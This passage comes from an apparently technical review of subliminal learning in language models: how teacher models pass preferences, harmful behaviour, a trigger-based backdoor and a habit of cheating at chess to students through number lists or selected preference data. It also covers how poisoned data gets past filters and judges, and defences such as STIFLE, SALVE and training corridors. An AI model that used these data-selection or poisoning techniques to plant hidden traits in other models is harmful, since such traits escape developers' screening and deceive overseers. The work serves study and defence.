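To separate the two roles, Tang and colleagues paired every snapshot with every other. A formula that multiplied the teacher's score for teaching by the student's score for learning, and adjusted for how close together the two snapshots were, accounted for 95% to 98% of the variation in transfer. Sharing weights is therefore only one influence on the strength of transfer, and the theorem does not explain why some snapshots teach or learn better than others.

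With soft labels, pairs of identical models had no consistent advantage over pairs of different ones. This need not contradict the theorem, because soft labels can expose a preference directly. A teacher that prefers bears gives "bear" and related words a higher probability in ordinary text, and any student can learn from that. When Tang and colleagues kept only the teacher's ten likeliest tokens at each position and removed animal names from the loss, transfer within a single model fell sharply but did not disappear. Almost no transfer remained from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M.

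## What the student learns inside a language model

Shared weights explain why a student moves towards its teacher, but not what changes inside a language model when training on lists of numbers makes it prefer owls, or why the same procedure can fail for raccoons. Some researchers have looked for the numbers that carry a preference, and others for what training adds to the student's activations.

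### Which numbers carry the preference

Zur, Loftus and colleagues, in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, start from the last step of a language model, which computes the logit of each token $v$ from the final activations $h$ and a fixed vector $u_v$ for that token:

$$z_v = u_v\cdot h$$

In Qwen2.5-7B, $h$ contains 3,584 numbers and the vocabulary is far larger, so the token vectors can't all be perpendicular to one another. If a love of owls moves $h$ a distance $\varepsilon$ along $u_{\text{owl}}$, the logit of every other token $v$ changes by $\varepsilon\,u_v\cdot u_{\text{owl}}$. Zur and colleagues call two tokens entangled when raising the probability of one also raises the other's, as with "owl" and "087". On their account, a teacher that loves owls writes "087" slightly too often, and a student that learns to do the same also becomes more likely to answer "owl".

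They tested this without any training, by telling Qwen2.5-7B in its system prompt that it loved a certain number. The number "087" moved "owl" from a probability of about 1% into the five most likely answers, and "23" raised "cat" from 1% to 90%. This worked for 12 of 18 animals, compared with 7 of 18 for training on number lists. In the original experiment, for most animals, the entangled numbers also appeared more often in that animal's lists than in the lists for other animals.

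Entangled numbers usually have low probabilities, so a teacher that never writes unlikely tokens should pass on much less. When Zur and colleagues barred GPT-4.1 nano from writing any token with a probability below 5%, the success rate for owls fell from 60% to about 28%, which leaves nearly half of the effect unexplained. According to Blank and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) still found transfer after excluding entangled tokens from the training data. Blank and colleagues add that entanglement alone does not explain why a student that loves cats never names them as its least favourite animal.

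Schrodi and colleagues trace the signal to divergence tokens, the positions in a list where teachers with different favourites would write different tokens. Suppose an owl teacher and a cat teacher would both continue a list with 7, but the owl teacher would then write 8 and the cat teacher 9. Only the position after the 7 is a divergence token. Such positions are rare, but Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that leaving them out of the loss eliminates the transfer. This locates the signal in the data but doesn't explain how learning to write 8 instead of 9 makes a model favour owls.

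### A single direction in the activations

Blank and colleagues propose that the student learns a steering vector. They compare two average shifts in activations, measured on the same number prompts $x$:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \text{mean}_x\big[h_{\text{original}}(\text{trait prompt}, x) - h_{\text{original}}(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\big]$$

$$v_{\text{student}} = \text{mean}_x\big[h_{\text{student}}(\text{neutral prompt}, x) - h_{\text{original}}(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\big]$$

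The teacher vector is what the instruction to love cats adds to the original model. The student vector is what fine-tuning adds when the instruction is absent. If the account is right, the two vectors should point in nearly the same direction.

A steering vector for cats makes the model favour cats when someone asks about animals. It also shifts which digits the model writes, in ways that have no meaning and differ from model to model. Filtering the teacher's number lists removes any mention of cats but leaves the shift in digits. The student learns the vector to reproduce that shift, and so also acquires the preference for cats.

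During the first 1,000 training steps, the cosine between the two vectors rose steadily, but it stayed at about 0.1 for a control student. Because some of the similarity could come from a direction that all the number-writing students share, Blank and colleagues subtracted the average over all traits. After that, matching teachers and students still had similar vectors, while the cosine for mismatched pairs was typically near zero.

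They then tested whether the vectors cause the behaviour:

- Removing $v_{\text{teacher}}$ from the teacher's activations while it wrote the lists prevented nearly all of the transfer, even though the teacher still had its instruction to love cats.
- Lists from a model steered with $v_{\text{teacher}}$, with no such instruction, did pass the preference on.
- Steering the original model with $v_{\text{student}}$ produced much of the preference without training.
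- Resetting the student's activations along $v_{\text{student}}$ to their original values removed more than half of the preference.

The results were similar for a teacher fine-tuned to prefer cats. Its student named cats in 19.2% of answers. Steering the original model with the student vector reproduced 58% of that preference, and removing the vector from the student eliminated over 80% of it.

So one direction accounts for much but not all of the effect. These figures may be somewhat favourable, because Blank and colleagues chose the layer and strength of the steering separately for each test. They also measured how well the original model predicted the cat teacher's lists, which does not depend on training a student. Adding the teacher vector at one token position lowered the loss per token from 0.727 to 0.682, about 32% of the improvement from giving the model the full instruction.

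A student can learn the vector without showing any visible trait. Blank and colleagues steered teachers with random vectors and with vectors for styles such as pirate speech, and trained each student on 100,000 number lists. Students learned the vector in every case, with a cosine above 0.5, but their ordinary answers changed only when the vector had a strong effect on the teacher's answers. Students learned the vectors for baby talk and Gen Z slang, which showed in under 20% of the steered teacher's answers, but did not talk that way.

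This account does not extend to the digit classifier. Adding a constant vector to a layer's activations has the same effect as changing that layer's biases, the constants it adds to its outputs. When Blank and colleagues trained only the biases of a digit student, its accuracy stayed close to the 10% expected from guessing.

### Predicting which preferences pass

If the student learns a vector, it should pick up a preference only when that vector can produce the preference. Across 16 animals in Qwen2.5-7B, how well the teacher vector steered the original model correlated at 0.75 with how often the trained student named the animal. Students never picked up the preference for four of the animals, including rabbits and frogs, and the vectors for those four had no effect on the original model either.

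Later results weaken this prediction. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found strong transfer of preferences for rabbits and frogs in the same model. They used rank-1 LoRA and a higher learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, though only a narrow range of rates worked. A more thorough search for steering vectors might have found ones that work for these animals too. If not, a failure to steer does not reliably predict a failure to transfer.

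The vector account also suggests that preferences rarely pass between different models because each model represents concepts in its own way. Blank and colleagues added steering vectors for ten animals and emotions to two models and measured how well each steered model predicted lists from teachers with the same traits. Each model's vectors helped it predict its own lists, but OLMo's vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's. For two versions of OLMo 3 derived from the same base, each version's vectors helped predict the other's lists, though less than its own.

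A student may not pick up its teacher's preference even when both belong to the same model family. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student of a 7-billion-parameter teacher that preferred cats named cats in 67.7% of answers, up from 2.0%. When Qwen2.5 students of four other sizes were trained on the same lists, their rates changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 points. Feng and colleagues found a small effect between families when they used far more data. After training on one million of Qwen's lists, a Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, compared with none of 1,000 before. Qwen students trained on the same lists named cats in 57% to 80% of theirs.

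### Skills and backdoors

A favourite animal is simple enough to put in a system prompt, so a single vector might capture it more easily than other traits. *Beyond Owls* tests this with skills that the researchers could not produce by prompting.

One skill was counting how often a letter occurs in a string of words. The original Qwen model was right 27.3% of the time, and the best instruction raised this only to 29.8%. The researchers trained a teacher to 95.2% accuracy, had it answer 11,000 ordinary requests unrelated to spelling, and trained a student on the answers. The student reached 59.8%. When they applied LoRA to more of the model, the student reached 44.1% and a control student scored 26.6%.

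The other skill was predicting the outputs of a small network with random weights, which the original model could not have encountered. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn the task. The student trained on 250,000 lists of words and 10,000 ordinary answers, with digits removed, by matching the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens. It reached an $R^2$ (the share of the variation in the outputs that the predictions explain) of 0.38, compared with 0.92 for the teacher and 0.27 for a simple linear formula fitted to the task. A student trained on the teacher's written text instead scored zero, although it learned to answer with four whole numbers.

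The researchers then optimized a steering vector directly on labelled examples of each task and compared it with the best student.

| Test | Steering vector | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Letter counts of 0 to 10 (% correct) | 48.8 | 59.8 |
| Letter counts of 11 to 15 (% correct) | 0.0 | 11.1 |
| Random network, whole-number inputs ($R^2$) | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Random network, inputs shifted by one half ($R^2$) | 0.11 | 0.29 |
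| Random network, inputs written as words ($R^2$) | −0.13 | 0.16 |

The vector, which acted at one layer and on one token, did about as well as the student on the random network's usual inputs but worse on unfamiliar ones. This is good evidence that a student can learn more than a single-layer vector can express, especially since the vector was trained on the task itself. It is weaker evidence against Blank and colleagues, who sometimes steered at every layer and made no claim about skills learned through fine-tuning.

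A backdoor also passed from teacher to student through number lists. The teacher answered in French when a question contained a female name and in English otherwise. Three students trained to match its probabilities on about 90,000 lists answered in French for 23.5% of questions with female names and for none with male names or no names. The rate for female names ranged from 15.0% to 38.8% across the students.

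A constant vector can produce a conditional rule like this, because later layers can respond to it differently depending on the rest of the prompt. In another run, the teacher was the original model with a steering vector added, and its student acquired the backdoor from 4.5 million lists. A steered teacher also passed on a habit of cheating at chess. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for controls.

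A student trained with LoRA can learn something between a constant vector and an arbitrary change. With a rank of 1, the adapter turns a layer's input $x$ into the addition

$$BAx = b\,(a\cdot x)$$

It always adds the same direction $b$, but the amount, $a\cdot x$, depends on the input $x$. A steering vector is the special case in which $a\cdot x$ is constant. Feng and colleagues found that a letter-counting teacher kept most of its skill when they reduced the change in each weight matrix to two such directions, while a backdoor like the French one needed about three. The skills may therefore need only a few directions, if the strength of each can vary with the input.

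### Whether the effect depends on LoRA

Most of these experiments use LoRA, and Nief and colleagues argue that the transfer is an artifact of it. They trained Qwen students at ranks from 1 to 512 and found that the preference was strongest at intermediate ranks. Students of a teacher that preferred wolves named wolves in 1.2% of answers at rank 1, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512, compared with 8.9% for the original model. The preference for cats peaked at rank 8. Full fine-tuning did not pass on the preference, and Blank and colleagues found the same in three models.

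But Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate at every rank. Feng and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall with that setting, then chose the best learning rate for each rank separately. The low ranks needed much higher rates, and with those rates they transferred the preference most strongly. With about 25,800 lists, students named cats in 87% of answers at rank 1 and in 3% after full fine-tuning. The pattern held for all four animals tested.

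Choosing the rate that gives the most transfer shows how strong the effect can be, but in practice a developer would more likely choose the rate that makes the student best at predicting lists held out from training. When Feng and colleagues did that, transfer still declined with rank for cats and dolphins, but it was small at every rank for owls and dogs.

They attribute the decline to regularization, which is anything that limits how freely training can fit the data. A low rank regularizes by restricting the directions in which the weights can change. If regularization helps, other forms of it should also help high-rank students. They tested this with two penalties applied after every training step. The L2 penalty shrinks each adapter weight by a fixed proportion, and the L1 penalty moves it towards zero by a fixed amount, so many weights become exactly zero.

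The students in the table trained on 10,000 lists from a cat teacher. Effective rank measures how many directions the change in weights is spread across. The last column shows the preference after keeping only the strongest direction in each weight matrix.

| Student | Names cats (%) | Effective rank | Strongest direction only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 8 | 62 | 4.3 | 55 |
| Rank 128 | 0 | 36.6 | 1 |
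| Rank 128, L1 penalty | 80 | 21.0 | 71 |
| Rank 128, L2 penalty | 78 | 1.4 | 72 |
| Rank 256, L2 penalty | 79 | 1.6 | 82 |

Each row comes from one training run, but the difference is very large. Adding the penalties, which a developer might do to prevent side effects, turned a student that never named cats into one that named them about four times in five.

More data had a similar effect. With 500,000 different lists, students acquired a strong preference at every LoRA rank and under full fine-tuning. Transfer therefore doesn't require LoRA, although LoRA makes it possible with much less data. Repeating the same lists was much less effective. High-rank students trained 40 times on 10,000 lists had a weaker preference than students trained twice on 25,800 lists.

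Feng and colleagues suggest that a love of cats is a simple change that makes all of the teacher's lists slightly more likely. A student with enough freedom can instead fit a small dataset by memorizing individual lists, but this gets harder as the number of different lists grows. The fully fine-tuned students only partly fit this explanation. One student trained on a million lists from an owl-loving teacher named owls in 86% of answers, yet its weight change had an effective rank of about 1,900. Keeping only the eight strongest directions of that change lowered the rate to 19%, but scaling them up to the size of the whole change restored it to 86%.

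If simplicity is the reason, more complicated traits should need a higher rank. There is some support for this, since the French backdoor transferred best at ranks of 3 to 8 and the digit network's student improved up to a rank of about 16. Letter counting, however, showed no clear trend from rank 1 to rank 128. In each case, full fine-tuning passed on less than LoRA at its best, at least without large amounts of data.

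### Plain gradient descent and Adam

The optimizer's role is also disputed. Blank and colleagues found that the preference did not pass to the student under plain gradient descent, even when they adjusted the learning rate so that the student fitted the lists about as well as with Adam. The preference did pass when they used plain gradient descent with each weight's step size fixed at the value Adam had assigned. It still passed when they simply froze the 10% of weights with the largest gradients and gave all the others the same step size. This supports their view that Adam helps by holding back those few weights.

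Nief and colleagues got about as much transfer with plain gradient descent as with Adam, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce this using their settings. Feng and colleagues partly reconcile the two results. With a learning rate 15,000 times higher than for Adam, plain gradient descent passed the preference on from 100,000 different lists, but not from 10,000 lists repeated 30 times. Adam succeeded even with the repeated lists. Plain gradient descent can work, then, but seems to need more distinct lists than Adam does. This doesn't explain how Nief and colleagues succeeded with only 10,000 lists.

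### Where the student stores the preference

A student's preference can disappear when its system prompt changes, as it did in the chains of owl-loving students. Nief and colleagues trained students with one prompt and tested them with another. The prompts were Qwen's default, which names the model as Qwen; the same text with the names changed to "ChatGPT" and "OpenAI"; and an empty prompt. The figures show how often, in percent, rank-32 students of a wolf teacher named wolves.

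| Prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| Empty | 2.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |
| ChatGPT | 0.7 | 13.0 | 95.7 |

When tested with an empty prompt, students trained with the Qwen and ChatGPT prompts both named wolves about 13% of the time. The original model probably names wolves about that often with an empty prompt, so very little of the preference had carried over. Using the same prompt in training and testing doesn't guarantee transfer either, since students of a cat teacher almost never named cats when the ChatGPT prompt was used for both.

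Nief and colleagues then switched the LoRA adapter on and off at individual tokens. The student kept most of its preference when the adapter was active only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, and lost almost all of it when the adapter was active everywhere else. In students trained with an empty prompt, the preference depended instead on the adapter being active at the markers that separate the parts of a conversation. Every conversation contains these markers, which explains how the effect can persist without a system prompt.

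These results fit the steering-vector account better than the paper's title suggests. Because the word "Qwen" appears in every training example, the student can produce a nearly constant shift by attaching it to that word. Copying activations from the student into the original model, with a ChatGPT prompt, also produced the preference, and this worked at many token positions other than "Qwen". The word seems to activate the vector, though the vector can also have an effect without it.

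### Why so many lists are needed

Feng and colleagues show that more data strengthens transfer, but not exactly why. In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, the teacher has a known steering vector $D$ and the student trains only its own vector. The student could need a lot of data because small sets of lists contain too little information about $D$, or because the sampled digits are too noisy.

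The student recovered $D$ almost exactly from a few hundred lists when trained on soft labels, which remove the sampling noise. With the written digits as targets, it fell well short even after training on tens of thousands of lists. A small dataset therefore contains the information, and the extra lists mainly average out noise.

The matrix $G$ from the gradient-alignment theorem explains why the noise does so much damage. It stretches some directions of $D$ more than others, according to how much each affects the numbers. Let $\lambda$ be the stretch in one direction and $\delta$ the size of $D$ in that direction. After $k$ steps with learning rate $\eta$ on $N$ sampled tokens, the expected squared error in that direction is about

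$$\underbrace{(1-\eta\lambda)^{2k}\,\delta^2}_{\text{not yet learned}} + \underbrace{\frac{\big[1-(1-\eta\lambda)^k\big]^2}{N\lambda}}_{\text{sampling noise}}$$

The first term shrinks as training continues and the second grows. With $\eta=0.5$, the student learns 99.9% of a direction with $\lambda=1$ in ten steps, but only 5% of a direction with $\lambda=0.01$. After 1,000 steps it has learned at least 99% of both, but the squared noise is 100 times larger in the second direction than in the first. The directions that barely affect the numbers therefore take the longest to learn and accumulate the most noise.

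The best time to stop training should therefore come later with more data, and it did. With 500 lists, the error was lowest after 100 steps, and by step 1,000 it was almost three times that of a student that had learned nothing. The best stopping point was step 190 with 1,000 lists and as late as step 880 with larger datasets. Sampling many answers to the same 500 prompts worked as well as adding new prompts, because each new answer averages out some of the noise.

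This may also explain some differences between models. The vectors for five animals lay more in the weakly stretched directions in Gemma than in Qwen, and Gemma's students recovered them less well. But the analysis covers only small steering vectors and students that change nothing else. Feng and colleagues, who used LoRA and Adam, found that the preference kept rising slowly over 40 passes through the same lists, with no sign of a best time to stop training.

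### Random numbers and no teacher

Selecting data can have much the same effect as having a teacher write it. Feng and colleagues tested a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026) called logit-linear selection, which uses existing pairs of a preferred answer $r^+$ and a rejected answer $r^-$ to a prompt $p$. It scores each pair by how much an instruction $s$, such as one to love owls, would shift a model towards the preferred answer:

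$$w = \log\frac{\pi(r^+\mid p,s)}{\pi(r^-\mid p,s)} - \log\frac{\pi(r^+\mid p)}{\pi(r^-\mid p)}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to an answer. Students trained on the highest-scoring pairs can acquire the love of owls, although the model wrote none of the answers.

Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, went further by using lists of numbers drawn uniformly at random. For each number, they computed the dot product of $g$, the gradient of the training loss on that number, and $q$, the gradient that would make the model more likely to name elephants rather than other animals as its favourite. Training on a number should push the student towards elephants when $g\cdot q$ is positive and away from them when it is negative. They then trained a fresh student on the same lists but left the 27% of numbers with the lowest $g\cdot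 q$ out of the loss.

Llama-3.2-1B named elephants in 17% of answers before training and 80% afterwards. The rate fell close to zero when the training data instead left out the numbers that pushed towards elephants, and leaving out random numbers hardly changed it. The rate for cats rose from 2% to 54% in the same way, though the rates for some animals, such as polar bears, barely changed. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

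Random numbers therefore already contain many small pushes towards and away from any animal, which normally cancel out. A teacher's preference may work by upsetting that balance. The effect in this experiment did not depend on just a few numbers. When Long and Paulo ranked all the numbers by their push and left out one tenth at a time, the elephant rate rose steadily from 1% to 50% across the ranking. This does not contradict the work on divergence tokens, because this experiment had no teacher whose choices could diverge.

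The scores worked best when Long and Paulo computed them on a student that had already trained on the random lists. When they used scores from the original model instead, leaving out the numbers that pushed against elephants raised the rate to only 25–28%, and they do not know why. The most effective numbers also differed between models, even when the models' training differed only in random seed or data order. No number is linked to elephants in every model, so the same list can push one model towards elephants and leave another unchanged.

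## Screening the data and auditing the student

Since the same numbers can affect two models differently, a developer cannot tell what a dataset will do just by reading it. Developers can screen the data before training, limit how the student changes during training, or test it afterwards. Most of these methods help only if the developer already knows which trait to look for, though two recent ones, STIFLE and SALVE, try to work without that knowledge.

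### What each screen can see

A keyword filter catches only the words on its list. Madl tested a public blocklist of 403 offensive terms, using teachers that each favoured one of five words on it. He trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every token except the listed words that the vocabulary stored as single tokens. All five words still became at least 1,000 times as likely as before. A teacher that favours a word also gives more probability to related words, and the blocklist missed most of those.

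A language-model judge can catch associations too. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, had a teacher that loved lions continue lists of people's names, then asked GPT-4.1 whether each list referred to lions, however subtly. GPT-4.1 rejected every list containing "Lionel", "Leo" or even "Alison". It kept only 5,590 of 24,857 lists, but students trained on lists filtered this way still picked up the preference. It kept 26,965 of the same teacher's 27,358 number lists, because they contained almost nothing it could recognize as a reference to lions.

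Paraphrasing removes traces in the wording of the training data but not in its content. Rewriting Claude's answers in caveman style mostly stopped students from calling themselves Claude. But a model also writes the paraphrases, and *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* found that a biased model's paraphrases can carry its preferences. Paraphrasing also doesn't work on lists of numbers, because they have no wording to change.

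Other screens score the data using a model's internals. A persona vector is a direction in the activations that corresponds to a character trait, and a developer can measure how far each training example lies along it. In *Covert Influence between Language Models*, Shah, Chooi and colleagues (2026) found that these scores predicted transfer when the training data was text, but not when it was numbers.

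A score based on probabilities can work on numbers. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* compares how likely a response $r$ to prompt $p$ is under an instruction to have the trait and under neutral instructions, per token:

$$g = \frac{1}{|r|}\Big(\log P(r\mid \text{trait}, p) - \text{mean}_k \log P(r\mid \text{neutral}_k, p)\Big)$$

The researchers took lists written by a Qwen teacher that loved cats, scored them for owls, and sorted them into six groups of 10,000. Students trained on the two highest-scoring groups named owls in about 16% of answers, while students trained on the other four did so in less than 1%. The same sorting worked less well with Llama.

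The score is a poor guide to which kinds of data will pass on the trait. The highest-scoring Python expressions averaged 0.144, but students trained on them named owls less often than the original model did. The highest-scoring mathematical solutions averaged only 0.002, but training on them raised the owl rate from 1.1% to 18.7%. A developer also has to know the trait to write the instruction.

Madl's coverage score can be computed from the teacher's weights without knowing the trait in advance. It worked well in the digit network, but in a Qwen language model it did no better than chance at predicting which preferences would pass to the student. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 20% of harmless cases, it missed 70% of the harmful ones.

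### Numbers and ordinary text are different problems

The signal in number lists has no meaning that a filter could detect, but it also rarely transfers between model families. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* tested this transfer with three families. Each teacher wrote 40,000 lists, and each student trained on the 10,000 that it scored highest for owls. The table shows how often the students named owls, in percent. The original Qwen and Llama models name owls about 1% of the time.

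| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.4 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.1 | 0.8 | 29.3 |

Students from other families predicted at least 96% of the tokens in the lists correctly, so they had not failed to train. The contrast was even larger for harmful answers in Qwen. The Qwen student gave them 45.2% of the time after training on lists from a misaligned Qwen teacher, and at most 0.4% of the time after training on lists from the other two teachers. Choosing a student from a different family is therefore a good defence for data of this kind, although a very large number of lists can still transfer a faint preference.

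Ordinary text offers no such protection. Tang and Yen's students became more willing to accept harm after training on correct science answers from a model in another family. Researchers disagree about whether to call such cases subliminal. The word fits in its everyday sense, because nobody can see the trait in the data. But the mechanism that explains the number lists depends on shared weights. If the weights differ, the more likely explanation is subtle generalization, in which the student learns from faint cues that mean much the same thing to both models.

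Madl's experiments with single words support that explanation, although he calls the transfer subliminal. He trained Pythia teachers to favour a word such as "seven" and left that word out of the student's loss. The word's probability in the student still rose from less than 0.01% to about 50%. It rose just as much in RedPajama-3B, which has a different architecture and different training data. The other words whose probability rose most were "eight", "nine" and "six".

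In one test, also leaving out the 100 most closely related words cut the favoured word's probability from 49% to 3%. Leaving out 100 equally common but unrelated words changed nothing. The related words therefore carried the preference, and models trained separately on similar text learn similar relations between words. A preference for a single word is a much simpler trait than a willingness to accept harm, so the test doesn't establish what carried Tang and Yen's effect.

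If a trait passes to a student from a different model family from the teacher, the data probably contain something that a better filter could find. If it passes only to copies of the teacher's base model, filtering the data by meaning is unlikely to help.

### Preference data

Developers often train models on preference data, which are pairs of answers with one marked as better. Such data can carry a trait even if no biased model wrote any of them. For example, Aden-Ali and colleagues' logit-linear selection keeps the pairs that best fit an instruction, such as one to flatter the user.

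In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) used this method with a small OLMo model to select 25,000 of 740,000 pairs, once for flattery and once for misalignment. They shortened every answer to 20 tokens. All five models trained on the selected pairs acquired more of the intended trait than the same models trained on random pairs, and four of the five were unrelated to the selecting model. The trait is as hard to see in these pairs as in number lists, but it transfers between model families, as it does in text.

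Filtering can also fail against deliberate attacks. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned instruction data survived many data-level defences. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed that data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

### STIFLE: looking for what every dataset has in common

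STIFLE, the method of Egan and colleagues, looks for a hidden trait in the weights of several students. It assumes that a teacher's trait affects everything the teacher writes to a similar degree, while the skills that a student learns vary from task to task. The procedure has four steps:

1. The teacher writes $m$ datasets, each for a different task.
2. The developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each dataset and records the change in its weights, $\Delta_j$.
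3. The developer computes the average change $\bar\Delta$ and a matrix $S$, which measures how much the changes vary between tasks in each direction.
4. The estimated trait direction is the average divided by that variation, scaled to length 1:

$$\hat u = \frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\|S^{-1}\bar\Delta\|}$$

Suppose four students move by 0.9, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.1 in the direction of a trait, and by 2, 6, 2 and 6 in the direction of a skill. The average movement is 1 for the trait and 4 for the skill, so the average alone would mostly show the skill. Dividing each average by its variance, which is 0.01 for the trait and 4 for the skill, gives 100 for the trait and 1 for the skill.

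Egan and colleagues prove that this works if the trait is much more consistent across tasks than any skill and does not vary with any of them. The proof also limits the shared skills to $m-2$ independent directions, which is seven for nine datasets. $S$ has about 20 million rows and columns in their experiments, but the calculation takes little compute because it reduces to inverting a nine-by-nine matrix. Most of the effort goes into writing the datasets and training all the students.

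They tested STIFLE on Qwen2.5-7B with nine favourite animals and ten tasks, including number lists, lists of minerals, mathematics and news summaries. For each task, they estimated the direction from the other nine and removed it from that task's student:

$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta - \alpha\,(\Delta\cdot\hat u)\,\hat u$$

At some value of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the preference disappeared and the student still did its task about as well as before. Performance on code was not measured.

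A larger $\alpha$ can reveal what the trait is. With $\alpha$ between about 5 and 8, the student mentioned the animal even when answering unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is. At higher values it wrote nonsense. A developer could therefore look for a trait by reading a sample of answers at several settings, without knowing in advance what the trait might be. But they would need a test for the trait to choose the $\alpha$ that removes it.

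STIFLE returns a direction even when there is no trait to find. Egan and colleagues describe it as a way to produce a candidate for inspection, and they give no detection or false-alarm rate. Their tests were also favourable, because the teacher was the base model with an instruction to love an animal, so little else could be consistent across its datasets. A real teacher also has a consistent writing style, which STIFLE might find instead of the trait. It is also unclear whether STIFLE can find backdoors, because a behaviour that depends on a trigger may not affect every dataset equally.

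### SALVE: putting a dataset's effect into words

Hu and colleagues start from the usual experiment, in which a system prompt $s^*$ gives the teacher its trait. They keep the original model's weights fixed and ask which system prompt $s$ would make it most likely to write the same data. The expected loss is

$$L(s) = \text{mean}_x\,H\big(p(\cdot\mid x,s^*)\big) + \text{mean}_x\,D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,s)\big)$$

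Only the second term depends on $s$, and it is zero when $s=s^*$. With enough data, no other prompt fits better than the teacher's own, but finding that prompt among all possible texts is difficult.

SALVE first replaces the system prompt with 128 adjustable vectors, known as a soft prompt, and trains them to predict the dataset. These vectors don't correspond to words, so SALVE then prompts the same model to repeat its system prompt. The output is often generic, like "You are a helpful assistant". To improve on this, SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time. In each of 12 rounds, it tries 16 continuations of each of the four best texts so far, measures how well each predicts 256 training examples, and keeps the best four.

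Hu and colleagues tested SALVE with Qwen2.5-7B on number lists for four animals, with five runs per animal. It named the right animal in 18 of the 20 runs. One prompt it recovered for cats described an assistant "with a profound love for cats". The original model named the animal in 88% of its answers when given the recovered prompts, compared with 98% for the teacher's real prompt and 5% for the default. An earlier method that also uses soft prompts named the animal in 7 runs, and seven other methods never did. One of those seven gave GPT-5.4-mini examples from the dataset and scores for its earlier guesses. Its failure suggests that a language-model judge would learn little from reading the lists.

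SALVE also found the animal in lists that had hardly any effect on Llama students under the usual training. Llama students did acquire the preference when Hu and colleagues added 16 meaningless tokens to the system prompt, or trained only the matrix that turns tokens into vectors. A developer who trains one student and finds nothing wrong therefore cannot conclude that the dataset is safe for other training methods.

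Real datasets mix many sources. When Hu and colleagues diluted the lists with unbiased numbers, SALVE began to name the animal at about the same concentration at which students began to prefer it. SALVE was much less reliable when a steering vector had given the teacher its preference, since there may be no prompt that matches such a teacher exactly. In about a third of those runs, the search found a text that named the animal but selected a more generic one. Reading the rejected texts as well might catch some of these cases.

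The best evidence on false alarms comes from the preference data. A language model read each recovered prompt and made five guesses about how the trained model would behave, and a second model checked whether any guess matched the trait. On randomly chosen pairs, the prompts almost always scored near zero. On the selected pairs, at least one of three runs scored highly for nearly every student, but individual runs could fail. One prompt that should have revealed flattery contained only an offer to recommend a film. The recovered text can also include invented details, so it is better treated as a lead to investigate than as a finding.

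### Limiting the student during training

If the developer knows the trait, they can watch for it during training. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* does this with a fixed set of questions, each with some answers that show the trait and some that do not. Before training, the researchers measure how instructions to have the trait change the base model's probabilities for these answers, and reduce the change to a single direction $w$. Every five training steps, they measure how far the student has drifted along it:

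$$\delta = w\cdot(\ell_{\text{student}} - \ell_{\text{base}})$$

where $\ell$ lists the log-probabilities of the answers. They allow a narrow corridor around zero and add a penalty to the loss when $\delta$ leaves it:

$$\lambda\big[\max(0,\delta-\tau)^2 + \max(0,-\tau-\delta)^2\big]$$

The half-width $\tau$ comes from how much the base model's results vary between questions. The table shows how often students gave the unwanted answer, in percent, averaged over three runs. The last column shows the corridor's effect on accuracy at the number task, in percentage points.

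| Model and trait | Original | Ordinary training | With corridor | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, harmful answers | 0.0 | 29.5 | 6.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen, owl | 1.1 | 30.7 | 1.7 | −0.1 |
| Qwen, dog | 10.3 | 28.9 | 13.6 | −0.1 |
| Qwen, whale | 0.6 | 48.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Llama, owl | 1.0 | 17.8 | 0.6 | −4.3 |
| Llama, whale | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | −4.1 |

The method works well in Qwen, with almost no loss of accuracy. In Llama it lowered accuracy by about four points for every animal, although only the owl preference had passed to students without it. A developer who used the corridor as a precaution would often lose that accuracy when there was no preference to block.

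It's also unclear whether the corridor has to use the owl direction. In a separate set of runs, ordinary training gave an owl rate of 15.4%, and the corridor lowered it to 2.0%. A corridor built from the same questions with the animal labels shuffled lowered it to 2.6%, while one built from a random direction at right angles to the owl direction lowered it only to 13.0%. Holding the student's answers about animals roughly in place may therefore be enough. That would help a developer who knows only the general subject of the trait, but the experiment did not test this.

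A KL penalty is more general and needs no knowledge of the trait. It keeps all of the student's output probabilities close to the original model's, so it also holds back the skill the student is meant to learn. At the strongest setting tested, it reduced harmful answers in Qwen to 3.6% but lowered task accuracy by 12.3 points. Other general penalties can strengthen the trait. When Feng and colleagues penalized the size of the weight changes, a student that otherwise never named cats usually did.

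A less resource-intensive option is to store the weights at lower precision during training. In Madl's single-word experiments, this cut the favoured word's probability in the student from 51% to 4% in Pythia and from 79% to 16% in Qwen, because rounding erases many of the small updates that carry the preference. It had little effect on the more complicated habit of agreeing with users.

### Testing the finished student

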